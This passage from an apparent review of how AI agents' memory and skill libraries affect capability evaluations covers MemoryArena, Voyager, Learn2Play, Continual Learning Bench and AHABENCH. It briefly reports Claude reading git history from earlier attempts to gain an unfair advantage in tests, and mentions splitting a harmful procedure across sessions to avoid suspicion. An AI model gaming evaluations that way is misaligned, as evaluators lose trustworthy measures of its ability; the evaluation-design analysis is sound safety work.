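Average success across the five domains ranged from 9% to 20%. The best set-up was again a simple search of the original records by meaning. GPT-5-mini with its full history in the prompt averaged 16%, and Letta, the best of the five memory systems, averaged 14%.

MemoryArena contrasts these results with "near-saturated" performance on LoCoMo but doesn't give LoCoMo scores for the systems it tested, so the size of the drop is unknown. MemoryArena's tasks are also hard for reasons besides memory, which weakens the contrast. Agents still failed most of the time when the researchers gave them the correct results of all earlier subtasks, along with short summaries of how to do them. With this help, success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, from 6% to 11% in web search, from 0% to 5% in travel, and by less than two points in shopping.

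Some of the low figures are due to strict scoring. A travel task counts as a success only if every traveller's plan is entirely right. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89% of the travellers' requirements when it had the full history in its prompt, but still scored zero. An assessor who saw only the zero would have badly misjudged how close the agent came to succeeding.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, repeated part of the experiment with four set-ups, one of which used their own company's memory product. Again, no set-up completed a travel task, and the only success in 150 shopping tasks came from the agent with its full history in the prompt. They also found faults in the benchmark's software. When an agent gave no answer to a web-search question, the software sent the judge a record of the entire run. The record was too long for the judge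 to read, so the question was dropped from the results instead of scoring zero.

Mem0 at first failed all 20 of the web-search tasks that Zhan and colleagues tried. Its service rejects any record longer than 100,000 tokens, and some of the agent's records were longer than that, so the run never reached the final question. When they shortened the records, Mem0 succeeded on three of the 20 tasks. The original score of zero was due to a size limit in the software, but a developer could have mistaken it for evidence that the agent could not do the tasks.

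### Remembering and becoming more able

MemoryArena comes closer than LoCoMo to measuring whether experience is useful, but much of what its agents must remember is information that later instructions leave out. An agent that remembers buying a compact soundbar can choose the right mount, but it isn't any better at shopping. If the third session's instructions had mentioned the soundbar, an agent with no memory could have done just as well. In the mathematics tasks, however, an agent might learn a method from an early proof and use it in a later one. MemoryArena was also intended to capture this kind of learning.

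The results can't show how much agents gained from remembering earlier sessions, because every set-up kept some record of them and there was no stateless run for comparison. A stateless agent might still succeed at some tasks, since in web search, mathematics and physics only the last answer has to be right. The last web-search question also repeats all the earlier conditions, although the researchers removed questions that an agent could answer in a single attempt.

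An agent's ability to recall a fact can also differ from its ability to apply it. The database agent from *Continual Learning Bench* might correctly answer that electronics prices are in cents, then forget to convert them in its next query. Or it might get the right result by reusing a saved query that does the conversion, even though it has no note about cents. A recall test would pass the agent in the first case and fail it in the second, though it has improved at its job only in the second.

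Recall scores are still useful to a safety assessor when the information itself is dangerous. Someone might spread the steps of a harmful procedure over a dozen sessions so that no single request looks suspicious. This works only if the agent can later combine the steps, and questions that draw on several sessions test a similar ability. On LongMemEval-S, a small model using the best transcript search answered 74% of these questions correctly with only 1,000 tokens of retrieved text. Memora's much lower reasoning scores offer little reassurance, because its memory systems used an older model to answer. The newer models, which scored at most 10 out of 100, had to read the history directly, even when it was too long for their context windows. Uddin and colleagues did not test a newer model with transcript search.

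For most inability arguments, though, the assessor needs to know whether an agent that fails a dangerous task today would succeed after months of use. Recall scores don't settle this. An agent with a high score may remember everything and still lack the skill. An agent with a low score could still learn the task, because a developer can replace its memory system, and the agent may be storing what it has learned in code or files that the test questions don't cover.

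## What do Minecraft agents with skill libraries show?

When an agent stores what it learns as code, researchers can run the code to see what it adds. The best-known example comes from Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal. Players gather materials and make tools, and most tools depend on earlier ones. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamond. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that plays the game by writing programs and keeps the ones that work.

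### How Voyager builds its library

Voyager runs on GPT-4, whose weights stay frozen, and repeats this cycle as it plays:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the agent's inventory, surroundings, health and past tasks, and proposes a new task that should not be too hard, such as making a stone shovel. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
2. GPT-4 writes a short program for the task. Its prompt includes some ready-made control functions and the five stored programs that seem most relevant.
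3. The software runs the program in the game and returns any errors, along with messages such as a note that the agent needs two more sticks.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 compares the task with the agent's new state and judges whether the task is done. If not, it suggests a fix and the first copy rewrites the code. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
5. If the judge is satisfied, the program goes into the library. A cheaper model writes a description of it, and the software later searches these descriptions by meaning to find programs for similar tasks.

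New programs can call old ones. For example, the program that makes planks calls an earlier program to fetch a log if the agent has none. In a check of 309 retrievals, the right program was among the five retrieved 96.5% of the time.

### What did the library contribute?

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items. That was 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that splits a goal into smaller ones. Wang and colleagues also counted the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each material, over three runs:

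| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

Removing the library had little effect on making the first two tools, so most of Voyager's early lead over AutoGPT came from its other parts. The library mattered more later, when the agent without it tended to stop finding new items and never made a diamond tool.

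Other changes reduced performance more. When Wang and colleagues replaced the automatic curriculum with randomly chosen tasks, the agent found 93% fewer items. It found 73% fewer without the second copy of GPT-4 that checked its work, and less than a fifth as many when GPT-3.5 wrote the code.

### Starting again in a new world

These results mix what the agent can do with what it owns. An agent that already has an iron pickaxe will get diamonds sooner, whatever is in its library, and Voyager kept its inventory even when its character died. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues moved the agent to a new world, emptied its inventory and kept only the library. They then set four tasks, with three attempts at each and a limit of 50 rounds per attempt. Voyager had made none of these items in its earlier runs, though it had made a clock and filled a bucket with water. The average numbers of rounds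 were:

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (two of three) | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (one of three) | 30 (one of three) | never | 30 (two of three) |
| AutoGPT | never | never | never | never |

The first two rows compare a warm start with a cold start. Both agents use the same model and control functions, and both start with no items in a world they have not seen, so the difference between them comes from the stored programs. The researchers also chose the tasks, so neither agent could do better by picking easier ones. A developer who gives an existing skill library to a new customer's agent creates much the same situation.

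The library reduced the average number of rounds by 22% to 47%, but the agent still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. The library mostly made the agent faster at tasks it could already do. With a limit of 25 rounds, many of the attempts without the library would have failed, and an evaluator might have concluded that the agent could not do these tasks without experience.

AutoGPT succeeded in four of 12 attempts when it used a skill library it had not built, and in none without it. In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect between models. They let groups of three Minecraft agents share notes and programs, then gave one group's knowledge to a new group running on a different model. The new group survived better and progressed further. The experiments appear to use a single map, so this is a weaker test of whether the knowledge works somewhere new. These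 results mean an assessor can't assume that an agent will have only the skills it could learn on its own.

### How much help did the agents start with?

Voyager started with functions that people had written, including one that finds and mines a given kind of block, one that smelts ore, and one that attacks a creature and collects whatever it drops. It therefore did not have to learn basic movement or fighting, and many of its skills are combinations of these functions.

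Yuan and colleagues removed most of this help. Their agents can move, dig, place and craft, but must write routines for gathering materials and smelting. Yuan and colleagues also rebuilt Voyager for this interface and ran it on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much newer model. In 30 game days it never obtained obsidian, a rock that players need to reach a region called the Nether. Agents using Yuan and colleagues' method obtained obsidian with all four models tested and entered the Nether with three. However, this does not show how much the original Voyager's performance depended on its interface, because the original did not obtain obsidian in its listed runs either.

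*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave its agent more help by supplying the library in advance. The library has 40 basic skills and 183 compound ones, which check what they need before they start. If the agent has no iron pickaxe, the program for mining a diamond first runs the program for making the pickaxe. The library produced a diamond within five minutes in 22% of 120 trials, within ten minutes in 92.5% and within fifteen minutes in all of them. Because the program works out the order of the steps, these trials test the researchers' code more than the model's planning.

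The agent ran on versions of LLaMA-3, including one with only 8 billion parameters. Without the library, this small model could hardly write working code for the game. Training it on questions and answers from a Minecraft encyclopedia also helped. With the same library, the trained version defeated a zombie in all eight attempts, while the original small model succeeded in four of eight. Liu and colleagues also report that their agent beat Voyager on most tasks, but they ran Voyager on weaker models than GPT-4 to save money, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original Voyager.

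Someone could similarly supply a library for a dangerous task by writing the hard parts as programs and giving them to a model that could not have written them. An evaluator who tests the model only without the library would miss what the model can do with it.

### Was the agent learning or remembering?

GPT-4's training data presumably included a great deal about Minecraft. Wang and colleagues remark that an encyclopedia was optional for their agent because even GPT-3.5 already understood the game well. When Voyager makes an iron pickaxe, it may be discovering how to do so or applying a recipe GPT-4 learned in training, and the number of items it collects is the same either way.

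A model's knowledge of the game can also be wrong. In Voyager, GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, or burning cobblestone as fuel. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, found that a small model often repeated such mistakes even after feedback. They built an agent in which software, rather than the model, corrects the knowledge. It records how often mining, crafting and smelting have worked for each item. If all three keep failing, it assumes the recipe is wrong and tries the ingredients of similar items it has already made. When they changed the rules of the game, their agent coped better than earlier ones. Changing the rules is a useful control for prior knowledge, because an agent that relies on what it remembers about the real game will make mistakes.

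*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) consists of 20 text games invented with rules that no model could have learned in training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. The agent has to find this out by playing. It gets five or ten attempts at each game and can carry experience from one attempt to the next. Software scores each attempt automatically.

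Claude Opus 5's average score rose by 11 points between the first few attempts and the last few when its prompt included a full record of earlier attempts. When the software erased the record after each attempt, the score fell by 5 points, so practice without memory did not help. The score rose by 21 points in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and by 27 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

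Summarising experience into rules sometimes held agents back. In a game about making gems, after one combination failed, an agent wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Li and colleagues compared six memory methods. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record was generally the best. With Opus 5, some of the methods that summarise experience did slightly better than that.

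In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rules stay the same. Li and colleagues also ran these games without the changes, to see how much of each agent's learning carried over. The table gives the average improvement per attempt, in points:

| Model, in OpenCode | Same game each time | Details change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
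| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the game stayed the same but second slowest when the details changed, while Qwen 3.8 Max went from last to first. This may be because some agents remembered what had worked but not why. In the logs, they made the same choice, such as the third dish on a menu, even after the menu had changed. Testing a skill only in the world where the agent learned it can therefore rank the models almost backwards.

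People still had the highest scores, by a small margin. The best human result in each game averaged 84 points, compared with 82 for Opus 5 in Claude Code and 80 for the newer Opus 5.5 in OpenCode. This comparison favours the humans because Li and colleagues picked the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game.

Invented games are good for measuring how well an agent learns, but an agent in use also has what it learned in training. A model that already knows a lot about computer security needs to learn much less before it can carry out an attack. Assessors therefore still need realistic tasks to find out what an agent can do with both prior knowledge and experience.

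### Skill libraries outside games

Skill libraries are now common in commercial agents. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the rest when it needs it. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Agent Skills* (2025) that the specification takes a few minutes to read and leaves a lot undefined. Because a skill is a folder, people can copy it from one agent to another.

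Agents often write these skills badly on the first attempt. *SkillsBench* (2026) had agents write skills for a set of tasks, then gave only the skill files to a fresh session that attempted the tasks. Success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, while skills prepared by people raised them by 18 to 25 points. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also found that self-written skills usually failed to help with financial tasks. It notes that they might help if the agent could keep, test and correct them over many tasks, but it did not try this.

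*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) did test and correct skills. One agent attempts training questions. A second compares the first agent's wrong answers with the correct ones and proposes a new skill or a change to an old one, which a third agent writes. The system then tests the new version on separate questions and keeps it if it scores higher than the worst saved version. On SealQA, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 27% to 39% on questions it had not used for learning.

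One of the resulting skills was an instruction to search more thoroughly before settling on an answer. When Alzubi and colleagues used it unchanged on BrowseComp, another test of web research, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%. This is the right kind of test because the skill had to work on tasks it was not written for. But the sample had only 128 questions, so the improvement was about seven more correct answers.

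*Skill∞* (2026) gives stronger evidence that revision matters. On SkillsBench, agents had a success rate of 60.7% with its automatically improved skills, 56.4% with skills prepared by people, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills they simply wrote for themselves.

An agent also has to choose the right skill for the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that skills helped much less when agents had to pick them out of a collection of 34,000. When the collection did not include the skills prepared for the tasks, agents did little better than with no skills.

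### How a useful skill can do harm

Retrieving the wrong skill can be worse than retrieving nothing. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, published in September 2026, measures this by giving an agent a stream of programs to repair. The programs fall into nine families, each needing a different kind of fix. After each round, the agent can propose a short instruction for its later work, but it stores the instruction only if it passes a set of tests.

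In each of the eight main streams, the agent stored one instruction, about errors at the boundaries of a range. The researchers then compared two ways of using exactly the same instructions. These were the average scores over the whole stream:

| Use of the stored instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.775 |
| For every repair task | 0.713 |
| Only for boundary errors | 0.816 |

The instruction raised the score on boundary errors by 0.40, but it lowered the score on another family by 0.46 and caused smaller drops elsewhere. Six of the eight instructions made the agent worse overall when used for every task, but none did when used only for boundary errors. This is partly by design, since an instruction can't harm tasks that never receive it.

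The researchers also told the restricted version which family each task belonged to, an advantage that an agent in use may lack. In a larger experiment with 27 streams, it scored 0.848 with these labels and 0.810 when it had to work out the family itself. An agent that stored nothing scored 0.793. The benefit of storing skills nearly disappeared with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.909 without stored skills and 0.914 with them.

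If an agent with a skill library does badly, an evaluator should give it the right skill directly before deciding that the library is useless. The problem may be the retrieval software, which a developer could improve after release.

### Scoring an agent that chooses its own tasks

Voyager's score also depends on which tasks it chooses. Its instructions rule out building, planting and trading, mainly because the copy of GPT-4 that checks its work can't see the screen. They also tell it not to build a shelter, even at night. Its total of 63 items therefore doesn't measure whether it could build a house. It did build one when human feedback replaced the automatic checks.

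The large drop with randomly chosen tasks points to the same problem. A random task could be to get a diamond sword when the agent had nothing, and then the agent learned little. An agent that chooses its tasks badly can look much less able than it would with well-chosen tasks. A dangerous skill might be missing from a library because the agent could not learn it, or only because the agent never chose a task that needed it.

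Researchers can let an agent choose its own tasks and still measure its progress by repeatedly testing it on a fixed set of tasks, called probes. The code-repair study measured progress this way after every round, using hidden probes that covered all nine families, including those the agent had not yet met. The agent never saw its scores, so it could not use them to improve.

The new-world test could work in the same way. At regular intervals, researchers could copy Voyager's library into a new world, empty the inventory and ask for a compass, then discard anything added to the copy during the test. Wang and colleagues tested the library on only four tasks and did not report how its value changed as it grew. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (June 2026) still found no benchmark that tracked whether a skill improved over several rounds of feedback.

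A fixed set of probes can still miss abilities that nobody thought to test. An assessor should also read the skill library, since a new program may reveal such an ability.

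## How can a test separate learning from ability the agent already had?

An agent that does well on its hundredth task may have learned from the first ninety-nine, or it may have been able to do it all along. Voyager's new-world test separated these possibilities by giving the agent the same tasks with and without the skill library. Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, does the same for whole task streams by comparing stateful and stateless runs.

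### Tasks that require experience

The comparison is informative only if the stream contains information that the agent can learn and doesn't already have. Asawa and colleagues therefore require three things of a task stream. First, it must leave headroom, meaning that agents start well below the maximum score because they lack information specific to the stream. Second, its tasks must share some structure that the agent isn't told about. Third, the agent must be able to learn that structure from error messages, test failures or other observations in early tasks that help with later ones.

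Tasks strung together from an existing benchmark would rarely meet these criteria, because designers usually make them independent of one another. The researchers instead built six streams, and two or three specialists in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

| Task stream | Tasks | What the agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a product database | 40 | How the tables are laid out and which units they use |
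| Bug fixes in two software projects | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Scans of a radio band | 90 | Which channels are in use, including ones that are silent now |
| Studies of a fictional disease | 20 | Which patient traits predict survival |
| Poker against programmed opponents | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy |
| Sales forecasts for a fictional furniture shop | 12 | How fast sales grow for each product and city |

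The bug-fixing tasks fit the first criterion least well. They come from two public Python projects, tablib and tenacity, which may well have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.4 with no memory already earned about half of the available points on them, compared with 14% on the database questions, and no system gained more than 3 points out of 19.

The database stream also tests whether an agent can give up what it has learned. After question 20, the electronics table has a new price column with updated prices, but the old column is still there, so a query saved from the first half runs without an error and returns a plausible wrong answer. A table of product attributes is also renamed and loses some of its rows, and a replacement appears beside it. A stateless agent explores the database afresh and has no old notes to mislead it, so the gain can turn negative. Asawa and colleagues found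 that agents often stuck to early mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

Because the score depends on unused queries and a wrong answer earns nothing, an agent that always answers correctly but uses all 15 queries scores the same as one that is always wrong. This is fine for measuring learning, but an assessor checking an inability argument would also need the share of correct answers. Without it, a large gain could mean either that experience made the agent able to answer the questions or only that the agent needed fewer queries.

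### Gain and the level reached

Suppose an agent averages *S* in its stateful run and *B* in its stateless run, and the highest possible average is *M*. Then

gain = *S* − *B*

normalised gain = (*S* − *B*) / (*M* − *B*).

Normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved. It lets researchers average results from streams with different scoring scales, and it gives some credit to a strong agent that had little room to improve.

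Normalised gain also doesn't show how good the agent became. On a stream with a maximum score of 1, experience might move one agent from 0.40 to 0.55, a normalised gain of 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, and another from 0.80 to 0.85, a normalised gain of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. If an agent becomes dangerous at 0.82, only the second has crossed the threshold, although its plain gain was a third as large. An assessor therefore needs the level the agent reached as well as the gain. The gain is still useful because it shows that the test before release would have placed the second agent below the threshold.

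Averages of normalised gain also need care, because the gain can't exceed 1 but losses have no limit. If experience lowers an agent's score from 0.95 to 0.90, its normalised gain is −1, which would cancel out a perfect result on another stream. The maximum score used to calculate the gain can also be an estimate. For poker, the researchers estimated it by simulating an expert who knew each opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards.

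To compare levels of performance, Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised score, which uses the same formula but replaces each system's own *B* with the stateless score of GPT-5.4. A system that uses all its experience just to match stateless GPT-5.4 therefore scores zero, however much it gained.

### Plain context against memory systems

The simplest system in the benchmark keeps the whole record of earlier tasks in the context window. Others manage their memory in some way. Notepad has the model keep and revise its own notes, Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each task. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that hold one long conversation and summarise it when it grows too long. These are the results for the two models that ran with several systems, averaged over the six streams:

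| Model | System | Normalised score | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27 |
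| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |

Plain context had the highest score with both models. The researchers conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is a little too strong, because Mem0 gained just as much with GPT-5.4 and did better than plain context on the database questions. But no memory system was clearly better overall, and ACE cost more than three times as much for less than half the gain.

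Asawa and colleagues attribute this to memory systems storing hasty generalisations and outdated beliefs. An agent with the full record can go back and check what happened, while an agent with only a summary is left with any errors in it. The most striking example is poker, where Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands without memory, 340 with plain context, and only 115 with its own notes.

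Good notes don't help if the agent fails to apply them. In the disease stream, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, and the fifteenth study lacked data on the traits that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had covered those traits, but the agent decided that the 28 groups belonged to some other study and gave them all the same figures. Experience can also mislead an agent. A forecasting agent decided from one round of feedback that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast no growth for five years. A round later it decided the opposite and forecast growth of about 16% a year, although its scores for the two previous rounds, 0.945 and 0.936, hardly differed.

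The researchers also divided each system's gain into two parts. The first comes from the first task after a change in conditions, such as a new poker opponent, when the agent has only older experience to rely on. The second comes from later tasks under the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did best on the first part, while plain context and Claude Code did best on the second. GPT-5.4 with plain context gained almost nothing on the first part, so it adapted to current conditions but carried little over when they changed.

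These results are already dated. In late November 2026 the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed the same 12 systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 from April. (It also gives Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad a normalised score of 13.2%, well above the published 3.5%, though the gain is the same.)

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, later tested a better memory system, RIKA, on the same six streams. RIKA splits what an agent has learned into single claims. It stores a claim at once if the agent observed it directly, such as the name of a column, but stores a generalisation only after enough later evidence supports it. It can also remove a claim when new evidence contradicts it. RIKA's average score was higher than plain context's with all four models, for example 0.232 against 0.183 with GPT-5.4. On five of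 the six streams, the GPT-5.4 scores for plain context, Mem0 and ACE match the original benchmark's, so most of the new evidence comes from the other three models. With one of those, MiniMax-M3, ACE also scored much higher than plain context. The advantage of plain context therefore seems to have been specific to particular memory systems in early 2026.

### How reliable is the stateless score?

Gain is the difference between the stateful and stateless scores, so an error in either score matters equally. Asawa and colleagues averaged five stateful runs for nearly every system but ran the stateless version only once for each system and stream. Their published margins of error for the gains on each stream are the same as those for the stateful scores, so the margins don't account for random variation in the stateless run.

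That luck could be considerable. Subtracting each gain from the corresponding score gives the stateless result. In poker, GPT-5.4's stateless winnings ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds across plain context, Notepad, Mem0 and ACE, although it had nothing to remember in any of those runs. The systems' different instructions may account for some of this range, but we can't tell how much from a single run.

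The disease stream shows how misleading gain can be when the stateless score is low. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of all 12 systems there, +0.80, but also the lowest score, −0.78. Its stateless score was −1.58, while the same model in the plain-context set-up scored +0.58 without memory. An agent that reported the study's average survival for every group, without analysing the data, would score zero on this stream, so the notepad system did worse than that even after its gain.

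Huang and Ma instead compare every method with a single stateless score for each model and stream, averaged over five runs. A system then can't look like a good learner just because its own stateless run went badly. The shared score also makes losses easier to see. With Gemini 3 Flash, every method they tested, including RIKA, did worse at poker than the stateless agent.

When systems give the model different tools or instructions, gains measured against a shared stateless score include the effect of those differences as well as the effect of memory. An assessor could run the product several times with its memory switched off to measure what memory adds, and run the bare model several times to measure what the whole product adds.

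### What should a reset erase?

An agent's accumulated state can be in several places, so running the agent without it requires a reset rule that covers each place. The rule can go wrong by erasing too little or too much.

| Where the state is | If the reset misses it | If the reset erases too much |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent rereads its earlier answers | It loses the instructions for the task |
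| Files | It finds code or results from earlier tasks | It loses files that the task supplies |
| Memory store | It retrieves old notes | It loses notes or skills that the product ships with |
| Environment | It keeps tools, money or stock it has earned | Tasks that build on earlier work become impossible |
| Weights | It keeps what later training taught it | It reverts to a version older than the one on release |

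Anthropic describes a case of the first kind of mistake in a guide to testing agents. In some of the company's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to a project's files) from earlier attempts, even though each attempt began with a new conversation.

The direction of the error depends on which run has the leak. If old files remain in the stateless run, its score rises and the gain shrinks, so an assessor may conclude that the agent hardly learns. This can happen in the furniture stream because agents keep a working folder between forecasts and can save data and even trained models in it. A stateless run there has to empty the folder as well as clear the conversation. If a reset also removes skills that every customer receives, the stateless score falls below that of the actual product, and the gain looks larger than it is.

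To reset an agent's weights, an evaluator needs a copy saved before the test. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, an October 2026 survey, adds that an agent's fast-changing internal state may need separate treatment from its weights. An evaluator has to know whether the agent is still updating its weights, whether the changes persist, and whether the agent uses them in later answers.

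When to reset an agent's state depends on what could leak. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets a different rule for each of its three parts. In the first, an agent solves a sequence of seven mystery stories. It may carry anything from one story to the next, but researchers erase everything before a new sequence because the same seven stories return in a different order or language. Without that reset, an agent could remember the solutions and appear to have improved at solving mysteries. In the second part, a person teaches the agent a calculation and then tests it with new numbers. The agent keeps its state between the lesson and the test but loses it before the next calculation. In the third, the agent runs a business for a simulated year, keeps its state throughout and loses it before the next run.

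### Learning from solved mysteries

In each mystery, the agent reads an incomplete story and can ask up to 20 questions to find out what happened. Another model, which knows the solution, gives short answers. The agent earns up to 70 points for a correct explanation and up to 30 for asking few questions.

The agent works through the seven stories with less and less help. For the first story it sees a complete set of good questions and answers, then only the first ten exchanges for the next one, then eight, and so on until it gets none for the seventh. After each story it also sees the solution. Cheng and colleagues compare its score on the last story with a cold attempt at that story by the same model, again without hints. They rotate the order so that every story comes last, in four languages and with three repeats, which makes 84 pairs for each model. The average scores out of 100 were:

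| Model | Cold attempt | After six solved stories | Gain | Average gain while hints remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6 | 44.4 | +2.8 | +38.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 37.1 | +12.6 | +50.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 36.3 | +4.1 | +42.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 9.4 | 15.3 | +5.9 | +56.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 18.5 | −3.8 | +48.3 |

Qwen 3.6 Plus gained the most but finished below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained very little, so the two measures again rank the models differently. Qwen's gain is also the only one the researchers can distinguish from chance. With only seven stories, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 10 to 15 points for most models, so the smaller gains in the table could reflect no learning or a fair amount of it.

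The last column shows the effect of mixing learning with help in a test. Agents with hints scored 39 to 57 points above their cold attempts, then lost 36 to 52 of those points when the hints were removed. Much of the advantage presumably came from the hints rather than experience, since the hints gave away part of the solution. Someone who saw only the attempts with hints could easily have mistaken assisted performance for a new skill. An assessor worried about an expert helping the agent should still look at the scores with hints, because they show what the agent can do with that help.

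Safety filters also affected which results could be used. Some stories contain violence or horror, and some attempts produced nothing the researchers could score, for instance because a filter had blocked them. Only 37 of Kimi K2 Thinking's 84 pairs remained, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost so many that Cheng and colleagues left them out of this part. Refusals would be far more common in a test of dangerous tasks, so the remaining pairs could be unrepresentative of what the agent can do.

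### Learning from a worked example

The second part of the benchmark uses calculations in the style of Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. An agent first attempts one version of a problem. It then receives either the answer alone or, under full teaching, the answer with an explanation and working code. Finally, it has to solve the same kind of problem with new numbers, and it can write and run its own programs.

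Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of 50 new problems after full teaching, which included an explanation and code, but only 6% when taught with just the answer. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 78% and 34%. All seven models scored at least 32 percentage points lower with just the answer.

These percentages count attempts that timed out or crashed as wrong. This lowers GPT-5.4's result a lot, because it answered only 23 of the 50 problems in the answer-only condition. On those 23, which it also answered in the other conditions, it solved 57% cold, 74% after seeing one answer and 96% after full teaching. Qwen solved none of its comparable problems cold, 9% after seeing one answer and 97% after full teaching.

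Qwen would have seemed completely unable to solve these problems in a cold test, yet one worked example let it solve nearly all of them. Much of this improvement may come from adapting the supplied code, and Cheng and colleagues haven't separated the effect of the code from that of the explanation. The distinction may not matter much for a safety assessment, because a user who has a working procedure can give it to the agent. It would matter for predicting what the agent will work out on its own, and the answer-only results are a better guide to that.

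### A final profit that hides the year

In the third part, the agent runs a vending-machine business for 365 simulated days. It orders stock, reads messages from suppliers, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. For each decision it sees the current state of the business and summaries of up to eight recent steps.

Cheng and colleagues recorded total profit every day and averaged it over the year. A business that earned at a constant rate would have an average of half its final profit, so a much lower figure means that the money came late. In the version without incidents such as phishing and broken machines, the results over five runs were:

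| Model | Final profit | Average over the year | Daily earnings, first 90 days | Daily earnings, last 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5,530 | $2,634 | $12.80 | $14.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2,643 | $1,237 | $5.69 | $7.67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $1,972 | $1,192 | $5.89 | $2.86 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | $495 | −$10 | −$3.34 | $2.83 |

Doubao made a respectable profit on average, but it lost money for much of the year because it kept buying products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. Two of its five runs went bankrupt, which happens at a loss of $500, so the other three must have averaged roughly $1,160 in profit after they found a workable routine. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, earned less as the year went on because it waited more and restocked less.

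An assessor looking for a dangerous level of ability has to score the agent throughout the test and check each copy's score as well as the average. An agent that crosses the threshold in spring and falls back below it by December would pass a test that scored it only at the end. If three copies out of five learn to do something, the average may fall below a threshold that those three have exceeded.

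The business can't show how much of the improvement came from learning. There was no stateless run, and erasing the state would have meant taking away the company's stock and cash. Earnings might rise because the agent understands the machine better or because it can afford more goods. Cheng and colleagues propose a way to separate the two, which they have not yet tried. They would save the business at some point, make two copies with the same stock, cash, orders and future customers, and give only one of the agents a lesson from earlier experience, such as a rule about which products fit. Any difference in later profit would then come from the lesson.

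### Which part of the state made the difference?

Even a clean comparison between stateful and stateless runs tests all the accumulated state together. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that a stateful run may carry conversation history, the state of the agent's tools and an external memory at once, so a positive gain need not show which of them helped. This matters for safety because a developer might respond to a worrying gain by switching off the memory store. If the agent was relying on scripts in its working folder instead, it would still have the ability.

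The survey recommends additional runs to rule out other explanations for a gain. If the agent does as well with its full history pasted into the prompt, the memory system's organisation of that history adds nothing. If it does as well with a fixed set of reference documents, it may not need its own experience. Another run should give the stateless agent the same amount of computing, because memory systems often make extra model calls, which could explain the gain. Evaluators can also block the agent from writing to an external store, block it from reading, or clear the store, and see which change removes the gain.

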